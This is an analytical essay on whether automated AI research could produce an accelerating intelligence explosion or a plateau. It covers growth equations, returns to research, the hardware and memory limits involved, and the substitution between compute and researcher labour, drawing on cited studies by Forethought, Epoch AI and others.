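In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, and the delay is mainly the time needed to train a new model. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which existing factories can often make. A new memory design might fit more bits on a wafer, or a new processor might need less memory for the same work. The delay is longer because engineers have to make, test and correct physical samples before production starts. In the chip production loop, which has the longest delay, AI and robots build the factories and the machines inside them.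 Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, expects AI to automate the software loop first and the chip production loop last.

The three types of explosion differ in how many of the loops they need for progress to keep accelerating. A software intelligence explosion needs only better software. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three loops. Each type can happen even if the one before it fails. If software progress faded because the laboratories ran short of chips, AI might still design better ones, and progress could pick up again. Davidson and colleagues add that a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, whereas a full-stack explosion would be spread over many countries and industries.

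A memory factory takes much longer to build than a new generation of models takes to train. If a laboratory trained a new generation every four months and a factory took four years to build, the laboratory would train twelve generations before the factory made its first chip. AI might shorten some of the work, such as adjusting the process until enough of the chips work, since this depends on analysing many measurements. But people or machines would still have to pour the concrete and install the equipment. The supply of memory over the first year or two of a fast take-off would therefore be close to what people had already planned.

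The financial part of this feedback already works without automation. Memory is so scarce that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the very expensive lithography machines they need. SK Hynix can also afford to expand, since its operating profit rose 632% year on year in the third quarter. The new factories will come too late to end the present shortage, but they could make memory much less scarce in the early 2030s than in the late 2020s.

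### The physical limits

However many factories there are, physics limits how much information a device can hold. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a bound on the number of bits, I, in a sphere of radius R that contains energy E:

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The energy includes that of the mass itself, E = mc², so for a device of mass m kilograms and radius R metres the bound is about 2.6 × 10^43 × m × R bits. A one-kilogram device with a radius of 10 centimetres could hold at most 2.6 × 10^42 bits. The B300 has about 2.3 × 10^12 bits of HBM. If it weighs about a kilogram, its memory is 30 orders of magnitude below the bound, or roughly 100 doublings. At one doubling every two years, reaching the bound would take about 200 years.

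Nobody expects engineers to get near this bound, since a device that reached it would be a black hole or close to one. DNA is a better guide to what ordinary matter can do. In 2017 researchers stored files in DNA at a density equivalent to 215 petabytes per gram, so one gram could hold about as much as the memory of 750,000 B300s. DNA takes hours to read, so it is useless as working memory, but it shows that matter can store data far more densely than DRAM does.

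Another limit applies to energy. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit at temperature T must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation. That is some 15 million times the minimum for erasing 16 bits, although a real multiplication erases many more bits than that along the way. The limit covers only erasing, and in principle a computer could avoid most erasures by running its steps reversibly, but nobody has built a useful one.

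Practical limits are much closer. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) adds up the energy that today's kind of chip must lose in switching transistors, in its wires and through leakage. It estimates, with a good deal of uncertainty, that such chips could become about 200 times more efficient than they were then. OpenAI's figures imply that its computing per watt has been rising by about a third a year. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 18 years. On the slope Cunningham and colleagues used, that gain would add about 35 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index with no increase in power.

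These physical limits do put a ceiling on capability, because a machine with finite memory has only a finite number of possible states. The same is true of any number of machines with a finite supply of energy. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a thirtieth of the power of one H100, so physics allows human-level intelligence on very little power. Nothing in Bekenstein's or Landauer's formula suggests that a data centre with a hundred million times as much power would have to stop near the same level.

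## When a self-improvement loop accelerates, slows or stops

Physics allows AI far beyond human ability, but how quickly a self-improving AI could get there depends on how its rate of progress changes as it gets better. Premise 3 of the argument for an early plateau is that software improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Economists model this with a simple equation, but nobody has measured its key numbers well for AI.

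### Three kinds of growth from one equation

The simplest equation for a self-improving AI is

dA/dt = k·A^p

A is the level of AI software, measured as algorithmic efficiency, and k sets the speed at the start. The growth exponent, p, determines how strongly past progress speeds up further progress. If p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year, so better software doesn't speed up progress. If p is 1, A grows by the same percentage every year. If p is above 1, that percentage rises over time.

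When A starts at 1, the solution is e^(kt) if p is exactly 1, and otherwise

A(t) = [1 + (1 − p)·k·t]^(1/(1 − p))

Suppose k is 1 per year. A thousandfold rise then takes about 61 years at p = 0.5, 6.9 years at p = 1 and 1.9 years at p = 1.5. In the last case A becomes infinite after exactly two years, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. But the first doubling takes ten, eight and seven months respectively, so someone watching only the first year could easily fail to tell the three cases apart.

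None of these curves has a plateau. To get one, the equation needs another factor:

dA/dt = k·A^p·(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. The factor is close to 1 while A is small, falls to a half when A is halfway to the ceiling, and reaches zero at the ceiling. The table shows how long A takes to get 90% of the way to a low ceiling and a high one.

| p | 1,000-fold rise with no ceiling | 90% of a ceiling at 1,000 | 90% of a ceiling at 1,000,000 |
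|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 years | 113 years | about 3,600 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 9.1 years | 16 years |
| 1.5 | 1.94 years | 2.05 years | 2.00 years |

At p = 1.5, raising the ceiling a thousandfold makes almost no difference to the time A takes to reach 90% of it. A even gets there slightly sooner with the higher ceiling, because the lower one starts to slow it earlier. Evidence about how high a ceiling is therefore isn't evidence about how fast a system will reach it, or vice versa. The equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas a real system has to finish training one model before using it to build the next.

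### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces new technology. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use it to study software as well as whole economies. It can be written as

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because some duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements get as technology advances. If β is 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage gain.

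The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β. If research labour grows steadily, technology eventually grows r times as fast. With r at 0.5, for example, research labour has to double twice for technology to double once.

Human researchers don't become more numerous when software improves, but AI researchers can. If a better algorithm halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Research labour is then compute multiplied by A. Writing C for the compute that runs the AI researchers and putting L = C × A into Jones's equation gives

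dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed set of chips, this is the simple growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. Premise 3 is therefore the claim that r is below 1.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2. Each time the software doubles in efficiency, the extra AI researchers speed up progress slightly more than the harder problems slow it down, so the percentage growth rate rises by about 7%. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and the growth rate falls by about 13% with each doubling.

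The derivation assumes that AI does all the research, and that algorithms which reduce the compute needed for training reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers by the same factor. It also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which matters a great deal if more labour can't replace it.

Another assumption is that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible. More researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have them done at the same time and combine the results. As an invented example, suppose β is 0.4 and λ falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as a laboratory goes from a thousand AI researchers to a million. Then r falls from 1.25 to 0.5, and a loop that was accelerating starts to slow. Epoch AI still expects automated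 research to produce a technological explosion, so this is mainly an argument that the explosion would come later.

Duplicated work is already a problem in human research. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. Another meta-analysis found only weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grew. If that pattern holds for AI, duplicated work could slow a self-improvement loop more than a shortage of good ideas would.

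### What happens when hardware stops growing

Hardware affects the loop differently on each side of r = 1. When r is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last. New chips can offset this by running more AI researchers. If hardware grows at a steady rate g, software growth settles where the extra researchers exactly make up for the harder problems:

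λ·g = (β − λ) × growth rate of A

which rearranges to

growth rate of A = r·g/(1 − r)

At r = 0.5, software doubles as often as hardware does. At r = 0.8, it doubles four times as often. In both cases, steady software growth depends entirely on new chips and fades if g falls to zero. If a memory shortage cut hardware growth from 2.5-fold to 1.47-fold a year, hardware would double 58% less often, and software growth would eventually slow by the same proportion.

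When r is above 1, software growth keeps speeding up even on fixed hardware, and extra chips speed it up more. A halt in hardware growth therefore matters most when r is below 1.

The next table shows how much. It assumes that AI has taken over all the research, that software is improving by 47% a year when hardware stops growing, and that λ is 0.5.

| r | Software growth ten years later | Total software gain over ten years |
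|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7% a year | 4.3× |
| 0.5 | 14% a year | 8.6× |
| 0.8 | 30% a year | 23× |
| 1.0 | 47% a year | 47× |
| 1.2 | 76% a year | 104× |

Over ten years, the gain does not jump as r passes 1. An r of 0.8 still gives a large gain, and an r of 1.2 gives less than five times as much.

The starting speed can matter just as much. If software were improving tenfold a year when hardware stopped, A would become infinite after about five years at r = 1.2. At r = 0.8, growth would slow from the first day, but software would still improve about 50,000-fold in ten years. These figures ignore any ceiling and any shortage of compute for experiments, but they show that even if premise 3 is true, capability could rise enormously before growth became slow.

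### Estimates of r

When research effort and technology both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort, so it seems easy to measure.

The best-known figures come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that research effort on computer chips had risen 18-fold since the early 1970s, while chip density kept doubling about every two years. Effort grew by about 7% a year and density by about 35%, so r was roughly 5. For the US economy as a whole, their figures imply an r of about 0.3.

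Ideas got harder to find in both cases, in the sense that each percentage gain took more and more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that steady growth in such industries requires ever more research effort. But an r of 5 is far above the threshold for a self-sustaining loop, so progress would have accelerated if better chips had automatically supplied more chip researchers in the same proportion. "Ideas are getting harder to find" means only that β is above 0, while premise 3 requires β to be greater than λ.

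Software is a closer comparison to self-improving AI. Erdil and colleagues studied several kinds of software, and had especially good data on Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have updated often since 2013. They could tell how much less computing each version needed to play as well as an earlier one. Progress was mostly gradual, with a jump in 2020 when Stockfish began to use neural networks. They estimated r for Stockfish at about 0.8. Their central estimates for other software were mostly above 1, but were too uncertain to show whether the true values were above or below that threshold.

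Much of that uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as research effort. For a chess program, research effort could mean the people working on the leading chess programs, or everyone working on programs that play games. Suppose the program's efficiency doubles while the first group quadruples in size and the second grows by 41%. Counting the first group gives an r of 0.5, while counting the second gives an r of 2.

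Other errors can push the estimate either way. If researchers also had more computing power for experiments, some of the progress credited to them came from the extra computing power, so r for labour alone would be lower. If a doubling of spending mostly raised salaries, real effort grew less than it appeared to, and r would be higher. Erdil and colleagues' data were often too weak to rule out λ = 0, which would mean that adding researchers made no difference, though they do not believe this is the case.

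For AI itself, Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort as a spending-weighted average of growth in human researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. They don't know the weights, but assume that total effort triples every year. They then list several estimates of how fast algorithms have improved, each of which implies a different r. Some of these estimates cover only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text.

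| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pre-training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pre-training, the estimate they use | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

If research effort only doubled each year, every value of r in the table would be about 1.6 times higher. The method also assumes steady growth, so its estimates could be wrong if AI has already begun to speed up research.

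A loop running on fixed hardware would lose the gains that depend on training ever larger models, so r might be closer to 0.4, the low figure for small models, than to 1. But recent improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun took a steady amount of effort, which implies that β was close to 0 there. That would make r very large, though the evidence covers only one doubling of speed.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reviewed the evidence on how fast research improves AI algorithms and concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns without new chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. This figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it seems a fair summary of estimates that run from 0.4 to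 2.1.

### Several loops at once

Forethought estimates that the two hardware loops are more likely to sustain acceleration than the software loop, with a probability of about 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone. Both hardware loops are also slower than the software loop.

Loops can accelerate together even if each would slow down alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, a 1% rise in software or hardware has the following effects on how much of each the AI industry adds per year.

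| | Effect of 1% more software | Effect of 1% more hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Software added per year | +0.6% | +0.5% |
| Hardware added per year | +0.5% | +0.5% |

The exponent is 0.6 for software with hardware fixed and 0.5 for hardware with software fixed, so growth slows in either case. If software rises by 1% and hardware by 0.9% together, the yearly additions to each rise by about 1.05 times those percentages. Progress then accelerates, because the additions grow faster than the stocks.

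The number 1.05 is the dominant eigenvalue of the table, treated as a matrix. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general test, which is that growth in any number of linked resources accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of their feedback matrix is above 1. With one resource, the matrix has a single entry and the test reduces to p > 1. With two resources that would each slow down alone, growth accelerates if the product of the two cross-effects exceeds the product of the two shortfalls from 1. In the example, the cross-effects multiply to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the shortfalls to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the combined loop accelerates. If extra software raised hardware production by only 0.3%, the eigenvalue would be 0.94 and the combined loop would slow down.

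The test shows whether growth accelerates, but not how long the acceleration takes to become noticeable. With an eigenvalue of 1.05, growth could look like an ordinary exponential for decades.

Davidson and colleagues also include the economic loop, in which extra output pays for more research. In their simulation, which is based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research but only 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. They report that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

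Much depends on that condition, and the simulation can't test it. The simulation also depends on how strongly each resource affects the others, which is mostly unknown. Cunningham and colleagues, who use the same test, count five more elasticities that need measuring once the model includes the economic loop. One is the effect of AI capability on economic output, for which they find little direct evidence. Their version also assumes that chips and data accumulate in proportion to output, so that doubling output doubles the number of new chips each year. In 2026, however, much of the extra money spent on memory has gone to higher prices rather than more memory.

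The same reasoning applies to the whole economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that in the usual models of growth through research, doubling both ideas and physical inputs more than doubles output. People can't manufacture workers, so economies have not grown explosively. If AI can do the work, a company can turn this year's output into next year's labour, and the same models then predict growth faster than exponential. The paper accepts that someone who thinks growth depends mainly on good institutions should be less confident in this prediction.

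### When finite resources rule out runaway growth

A fixed supply of power and memory might seem enough to rule out runaway growth. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, worked out when it does. Their limit on the growth of capability, I, has the form

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I)·φ(t)

The second factor, φ, is the fastest rate at which the hardware can process information that is useful for learning. Whichever is scarcest out of power, memory bandwidth and the bandwidth for moving data in and out sets this rate. Φ describes how much more a capable system gets out of the same processing. With φ limited, capability can't become infinite in a finite time if

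∫ dI/Φ(I) = ∞

where the integral runs from the present level of capability to infinity. The integral adds up the time that the system needs to pass through every level at full speed. If Φ equals I, the total is infinite, so the system never gets through them all. If Φ equals I^1.5 and I starts at 1, the total is only 2. This is the earlier example with p = 1.5, where growth became infinite after two years.

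A hardware limit rules out runaway growth only if the benefit of greater capability rises roughly in proportion to capability, or more slowly. If the benefit rises faster, the equation still gives infinite capability on a fixed set of chips. Finite memory would eventually stop Φ from rising like this, but the system could become extremely capable first.

The result also doesn't rule out growth faster than any steady exponential. If Φ is I multiplied by its logarithm, capability grows that fast, but the integral is still infinite, so Jafari and colleagues would class the process as safe from a singularity.

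Jafari and colleagues do not measure p. They propose that AI companies estimate it from their own records, by plotting the logarithm of the rate of improvement against the logarithm of capability and taking the slope. This would be hard because of the amount of data needed. By their formula, if the logarithm of the rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the logarithm of capability has one of 0.5, a company would need about nine independent measurements for an 80% chance of detecting an exponent of 1.5, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting an exponent of 1.1 would take over 200, many more than the number of major models a company releases in a decade.

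The value of p depends on the scale used for capability, although they claim it doesn't. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that each tripling adds the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Growth is then exponential in efficiency, which makes p 1, but linear in the index, which makes p 0. An estimate of p is therefore useful only for a stated scale. Erdil and colleagues suggest using a scale on which steady exponential growth in research effort should eventually produce steady exponential growth in measured capability. Efficiency seems to fit this better than the index does.

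### Chalmers, Thorstad and diminishing returns

The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the same threshold without equations in a 2010 paper that restated Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as a series of premises. The most important premise for take-off, proportionality, is that if a machine becomes more intelligent by some percentage, its ability to design intelligent machines improves by at least the same percentage. The argument would also work with a single ability that a machine could use to build successors with more of that ability, as long as other important abilities improved along with it.

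Suppose that each generation is 20% better at design than the last and takes equally long to build. Design ability then grows exponentially (p = 1). Even this is a strong assumption, because it means that r is at least 1 and stays there. Growth could be faster than exponential if, for example, each generation also took less time to build than the last.

In a 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, David Thorstad argues that people who predict AI will keep accelerating until it is far beyond human ability need much better evidence than they have given. He finds little support for the prediction in the record of research, where in field after field each further gain has taken more effort than the one before. One of his main examples is the 18-fold rise in chip research. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has typically brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess ratings.

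The chip example is weaker than it looks, because with an r of about 5, progress would have accelerated if better chips had supplied the extra researchers. Davidson and colleagues similarly reply that automating research can offset diminishing returns by strengthening the links between sectors and raising the output that funds research. Their reply doesn't prove Thorstad wrong, because nobody has measured how strong those links are.

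The evidence from chess depends on how progress is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, whether the players are beginners or champions. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither measure shows how much better a stronger system would be at research, which determines whether the loop accelerates.

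Thorstad has a stronger case on persistence. Even if r is above 1 today, β could rise as researchers use up the easier ideas, or λ could fall as AI researchers get in each other's way. No data set covers nearly as wide a range of improvement as an intelligence explosion would need. But if software was improving very quickly when AI took over the research, take-off could be fast without r staying above 1 for long, as the 50,000-fold gain at r = 0.8 shows. Nearly all the estimates of r come from periods when hardware was growing and people did most of the research, whereas the argument is about AI doing the research on fixed hardware.

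## Whether better software can make up for scarce hardware

On fixed hardware, better software allows more AI researchers to run but does not add chips for their experiments. Premise 4 is that better software cannot make up for missing hardware for long. Whether that is true therefore depends largely on how well more thinking can replace more testing.

### A hundred times the researchers on the same chips

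Gas and electric heating are substitutes, because plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Lorries and drivers are complements, because extra drivers achieve little without extra lorries. Economists measure where a pair of inputs falls between these extremes with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The usual formula with a constant σ is

F = [γ·E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

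F is effective research effort, E is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or AI) and γ is the weight on compute. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes E^γ·L^(1−γ).

Suppose the number of AI researchers rises 100-fold, compute stays the same and the two inputs have equal weight. At σ = 2, research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)², or about 30 times its old level. At σ = 0.5, it rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or just under twice its old level. The table extends this to larger numbers of researchers.

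| σ | 100 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30× | 266× | 25,000× | None |
| 1 | 10× | 32× | 316× | None |
| 0.83 | 6× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| 0.71 | 3.9× | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| 0.5 | 1.98× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |

The ceiling limits research effort, and so how fast software improves, but not how good it can get. Suppose that software is improving threefold a year when hardware stops growing and AI takes over the research, and that λ and β in Jones's equation are both 0.5. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited AI researchers could only double research effort, making progress 41% faster. Growth would then slow as ideas got harder to find, but software would still improve about 24-fold in five years and 77-fold in ten, compared with 243-fold and 59,000-fold if threefold annual growth had continued. Premise 4, if true, therefore implies a severe slowdown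 but not a plateau in the strict sense.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out when software progress could keep accelerating on fixed chips. The condition depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and cognitive labor. If σ is above 1, r, the returns to research, must exceed 1, as in the standard analysis. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as AI improved. If they did, a fixed team of humans could have set off an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

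The middle case, σ = 1, is also demanding. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. At σ = 1, labour alone then yields only a third of the returns of labour and compute together, so r has to be above 3. Estimates of r for AI range from 0.4 to 2.1, all too low.

### What AI companies' spending shows

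Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what companies buy. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to do the same research as cheaply as possible should raise its compute per employee by σ%. They collected figures on wages, staff numbers and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

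They fitted the data in two ways. When they used total research compute as the input, σ was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes. When they instead used the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

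The results conflict because compute got much cheaper while training runs got much larger. If the price of compute halves and the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment at a tenth of the size of the largest run costs five times as much as before. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as it became cheaper relative to staff, which suggests that they were replacing labour with compute. But if compute is priced by the cost of a large experiment, it rose faster than wages while companies spent a growing share on it, which suggests that they could not do without it.

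The second estimate depends on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ, but a change in the ratio over time would. Whitfill and Wu warn that their assumption in effect fixes the number of large experiments, so the second estimate "could be badly wrong".

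The first estimate is also uncertain. When they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements. If the inputs had equal weights, research effort would be capped at about 325 times its starting level, so the cap would hardly matter early on. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues against the idea that research depends on large experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of large experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. Algorithmic progress did not slow, as it should have if these experiments were the bottleneck. This is a good argument against a σ of zero, but some of that progress may have come from running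 known algorithms at a larger scale.

### Getting more from each experiment

Estimates of σ for other industries mostly imply a tight limit. According to Forethought, they run from about 0.45 to 0.87, and with equal weights they would cap the speed-up at between 2 and 100 times. Forethought thinks these figures are too low for AI research. Most describe what happens within a year or so, before companies reorganise to use the extra labour, and σ seems closer to 1 in the long run. They also come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.

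Forethought puts σ for AI research between 0.83 and 1, largely because its author finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible. It also says the exact value within this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the table of speed-ups suggests that the difference matters earlier, since with 1,000 times as many researchers, research is three times as fast at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.83.

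The case for a high σ depends on AI researchers getting more out of each unit of compute. One way is to run smaller experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. But small models don't reveal the value, or the faults, of some ideas. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". It also suggests that training GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time.

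Better extrapolation from small models could help make up for scarce hardware. If a laboratory can trust experiments a thousandth the size of its largest training run, it can do a thousand of them with the compute that one full-size run would take. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether the self-improvement loop accelerates. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller experiments were enough. This would probably be hard, because scaling laws that fit equally well can disagree by a factor of 14 or more when extrapolated.

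AI researchers might also choose their experiments better. Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, so an agent that knew in advance which would work would have needed a thirty-fifth as many trials. Bugs also waste compute, as do experiments that continue after the result is clear. If this waste took up half of a laboratory's experimental compute, eliminating it would double the number of useful experiments. Together, these two savings would reduce the compute needed for the same results by a factor of 70, equivalent to four to five years of hardware growth at 2.5-fold a year. A laboratory can make these savings only once, and the actual gain would be smaller because nobody chooses experiments perfectly.

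The formula also includes the number of researchers but not their ability. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but when experiments are scarce, researchers' ability probably matters more than how many researchers there are, because better researchers waste fewer experiments.

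Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. Epoch AI's article, which puts more weight on the compute bottleneck, estimates about a 15% chance of software progress of the same size.

### Testing the bottleneck directly

Ho and Whitfill propose two experiments, arguing that more analysis of old spending records will not settle whether better software can make up for scarce hardware. The first would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. The second would test how well improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. Ho and Whitfill accept that the second could need a training run as large as the leading companies' own, which few outsiders could afford.

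Nobody seems to have published the randomised experiment with human researchers. The nearest evidence comes from AI agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same agent and model on research tasks with a fixed compute budget. Runs that used more of their budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. This doesn't show that compute caused the higher scores, because an agent whose search is going well may keep going and so use more compute. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of their budget still carried out all 40 experiments allowed, using methods that needed less compute.

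Two test environments from October 2026 make better experiments possible. *RSIGym* (2026) charges an agent for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and stops its work when the money runs out. Experimenters can vary only the budget, which would show how much an agent's results depend on it. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the judgement of AI systems and human experts. The AI or human being tested chooses the experiments and interprets the results, and a separate coding agent runs the experiments, with a limit of 40 hours on one H100 chip. If AI systems came to achieve much more than experts within that limit, the reply about better choice of experiments would be considerably stronger.

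### How far software can shrink memory

Memory is the scarcest hardware in 2026, and software can reduce how much of it a model needs. The simplest way is to store each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models still held 2 bits of knowledge per weight when each weight was compressed to 8 bits, but only about 0.7 when it was compressed to 4. At that rate, a model full of facts would need nearly three times as many weights to hold them at 4 bits, so it would take up more memory than at 8. A model with spare capacity might lose less knowledge.

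The cache of keys and values can shrink further. Each layer of a Transformer has several attention heads, which look up earlier text in parallel. In the original design, every head had its own keys and values. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a 2019 design in which all the heads shared one set, which cut memory use but lowered performance somewhat. Later designs kept memory use low and recovered most of the lost performance, for instance by having groups of heads share a set.

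Developers can also compress the numbers in the cache. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh and Daliri, 2025) rotates each list of numbers at random, which makes the spread of values predictable, and then rounds each number to one of a few preset values. Zandieh and Daliri report no loss of quality at 3.5 bits per number and a slight loss at 2.5. The table applies these methods to a text of 131,072 tokens, assuming the 70-billion-weight model has 64 attention heads in each layer.

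| Sets of keys and values per layer | Bits per number | Size of cache |
|---|---|---|
| 64, one for each head | 16 | 344 GB |
| 8, each shared by a group of heads | 16 | 43 GB |
| 8 | 3.5 | 9.4 GB |
| 8 | 2.5 | 6.7 GB |
| 1, shared by all heads | 3.5 | 1.2 GB |

Sharing and compression together reduce the cache about 37-fold without much loss, from 344 gigabytes to 9.4. There is much less left to gain from compression. *PolyKV* (2026), which describes a compressed cache that several agents can share, gives the limit on TurboQuant's average squared error, D, at b bits per number:

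D ≤ (√3·π/2) / 4^b ≈ 2.7 / 4^b

Each bit removed therefore multiplies the limit on the error by four. Zandieh and Daliri also prove that no method of this kind can guarantee an error more than about 2.7 times smaller than theirs, so even a perfect method could save only about 0.7 bits per number at the same error, or a fifth of the 3.5. Larger savings would have to come from storing fewer numbers, by sharing more of them, keeping less text or designing models that need a smaller cache.

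Developers seem to reuse much of the memory they save. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the sharing of keys and values among the advances that made long texts practical, because without it the cache would have been too large. A company short of memory likewise has good reason to use the space freed by compression for longer tasks or more agents. Compression is therefore unlikely to end the memory shortage, but it lets the same chips do more work. Where the cache is the main use of memory, compressing it from 16 bits to 3.5 is equivalent to about 20 months of hardware growth at 2.5-fold a year.

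### When good data runs short

Data may be the next scarce input. The AI researcher Beren Millidge claims in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in training data. He compares Llama 2, released in 2023, with Qwen3, a much better model from 2025. Their designs and training methods are almost identical, so he attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's larger and better-targeted data. He calls his case "theoretically just vibes" and presents no detailed measurements.

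An earlier statistical study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is often cited on the other side. It found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. It attributes most of the gain to improvements that make each token of text more useful, rather than to those that make each weight more useful. Cunningham and colleagues take this to mean that data will not become a bottleneck, because models keep learning more from the same text.

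But the study can't distinguish between a model that learns more from each token and one that trains on better tokens. Epoch AI's article, by one of the study's authors, says that the result also fits Millidge's claim, but that the evidence is weak because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split.

Millidge proposed a direct test: train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment of this kind, using a model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent.

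This supports Millidge, but only at a small scale. The largest runs used about one sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, and large models may depend less on carefully selected training text because they have more capacity to absorb mediocre text. The scores came from ten fairly easy benchmarks. The experiment also couldn't measure what may be the main benefit of new designs, which is to make very large training runs possible.

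Better training data could help a self-improving AI with few chips, since an automated researcher can filter text in many ways and test each version on a small model. Ho and Whitfill nevertheless think a software explosion is less likely if data plays a large role. Most of the improvement in the experiment came from choosing better parts of the same finite collection of web pages.

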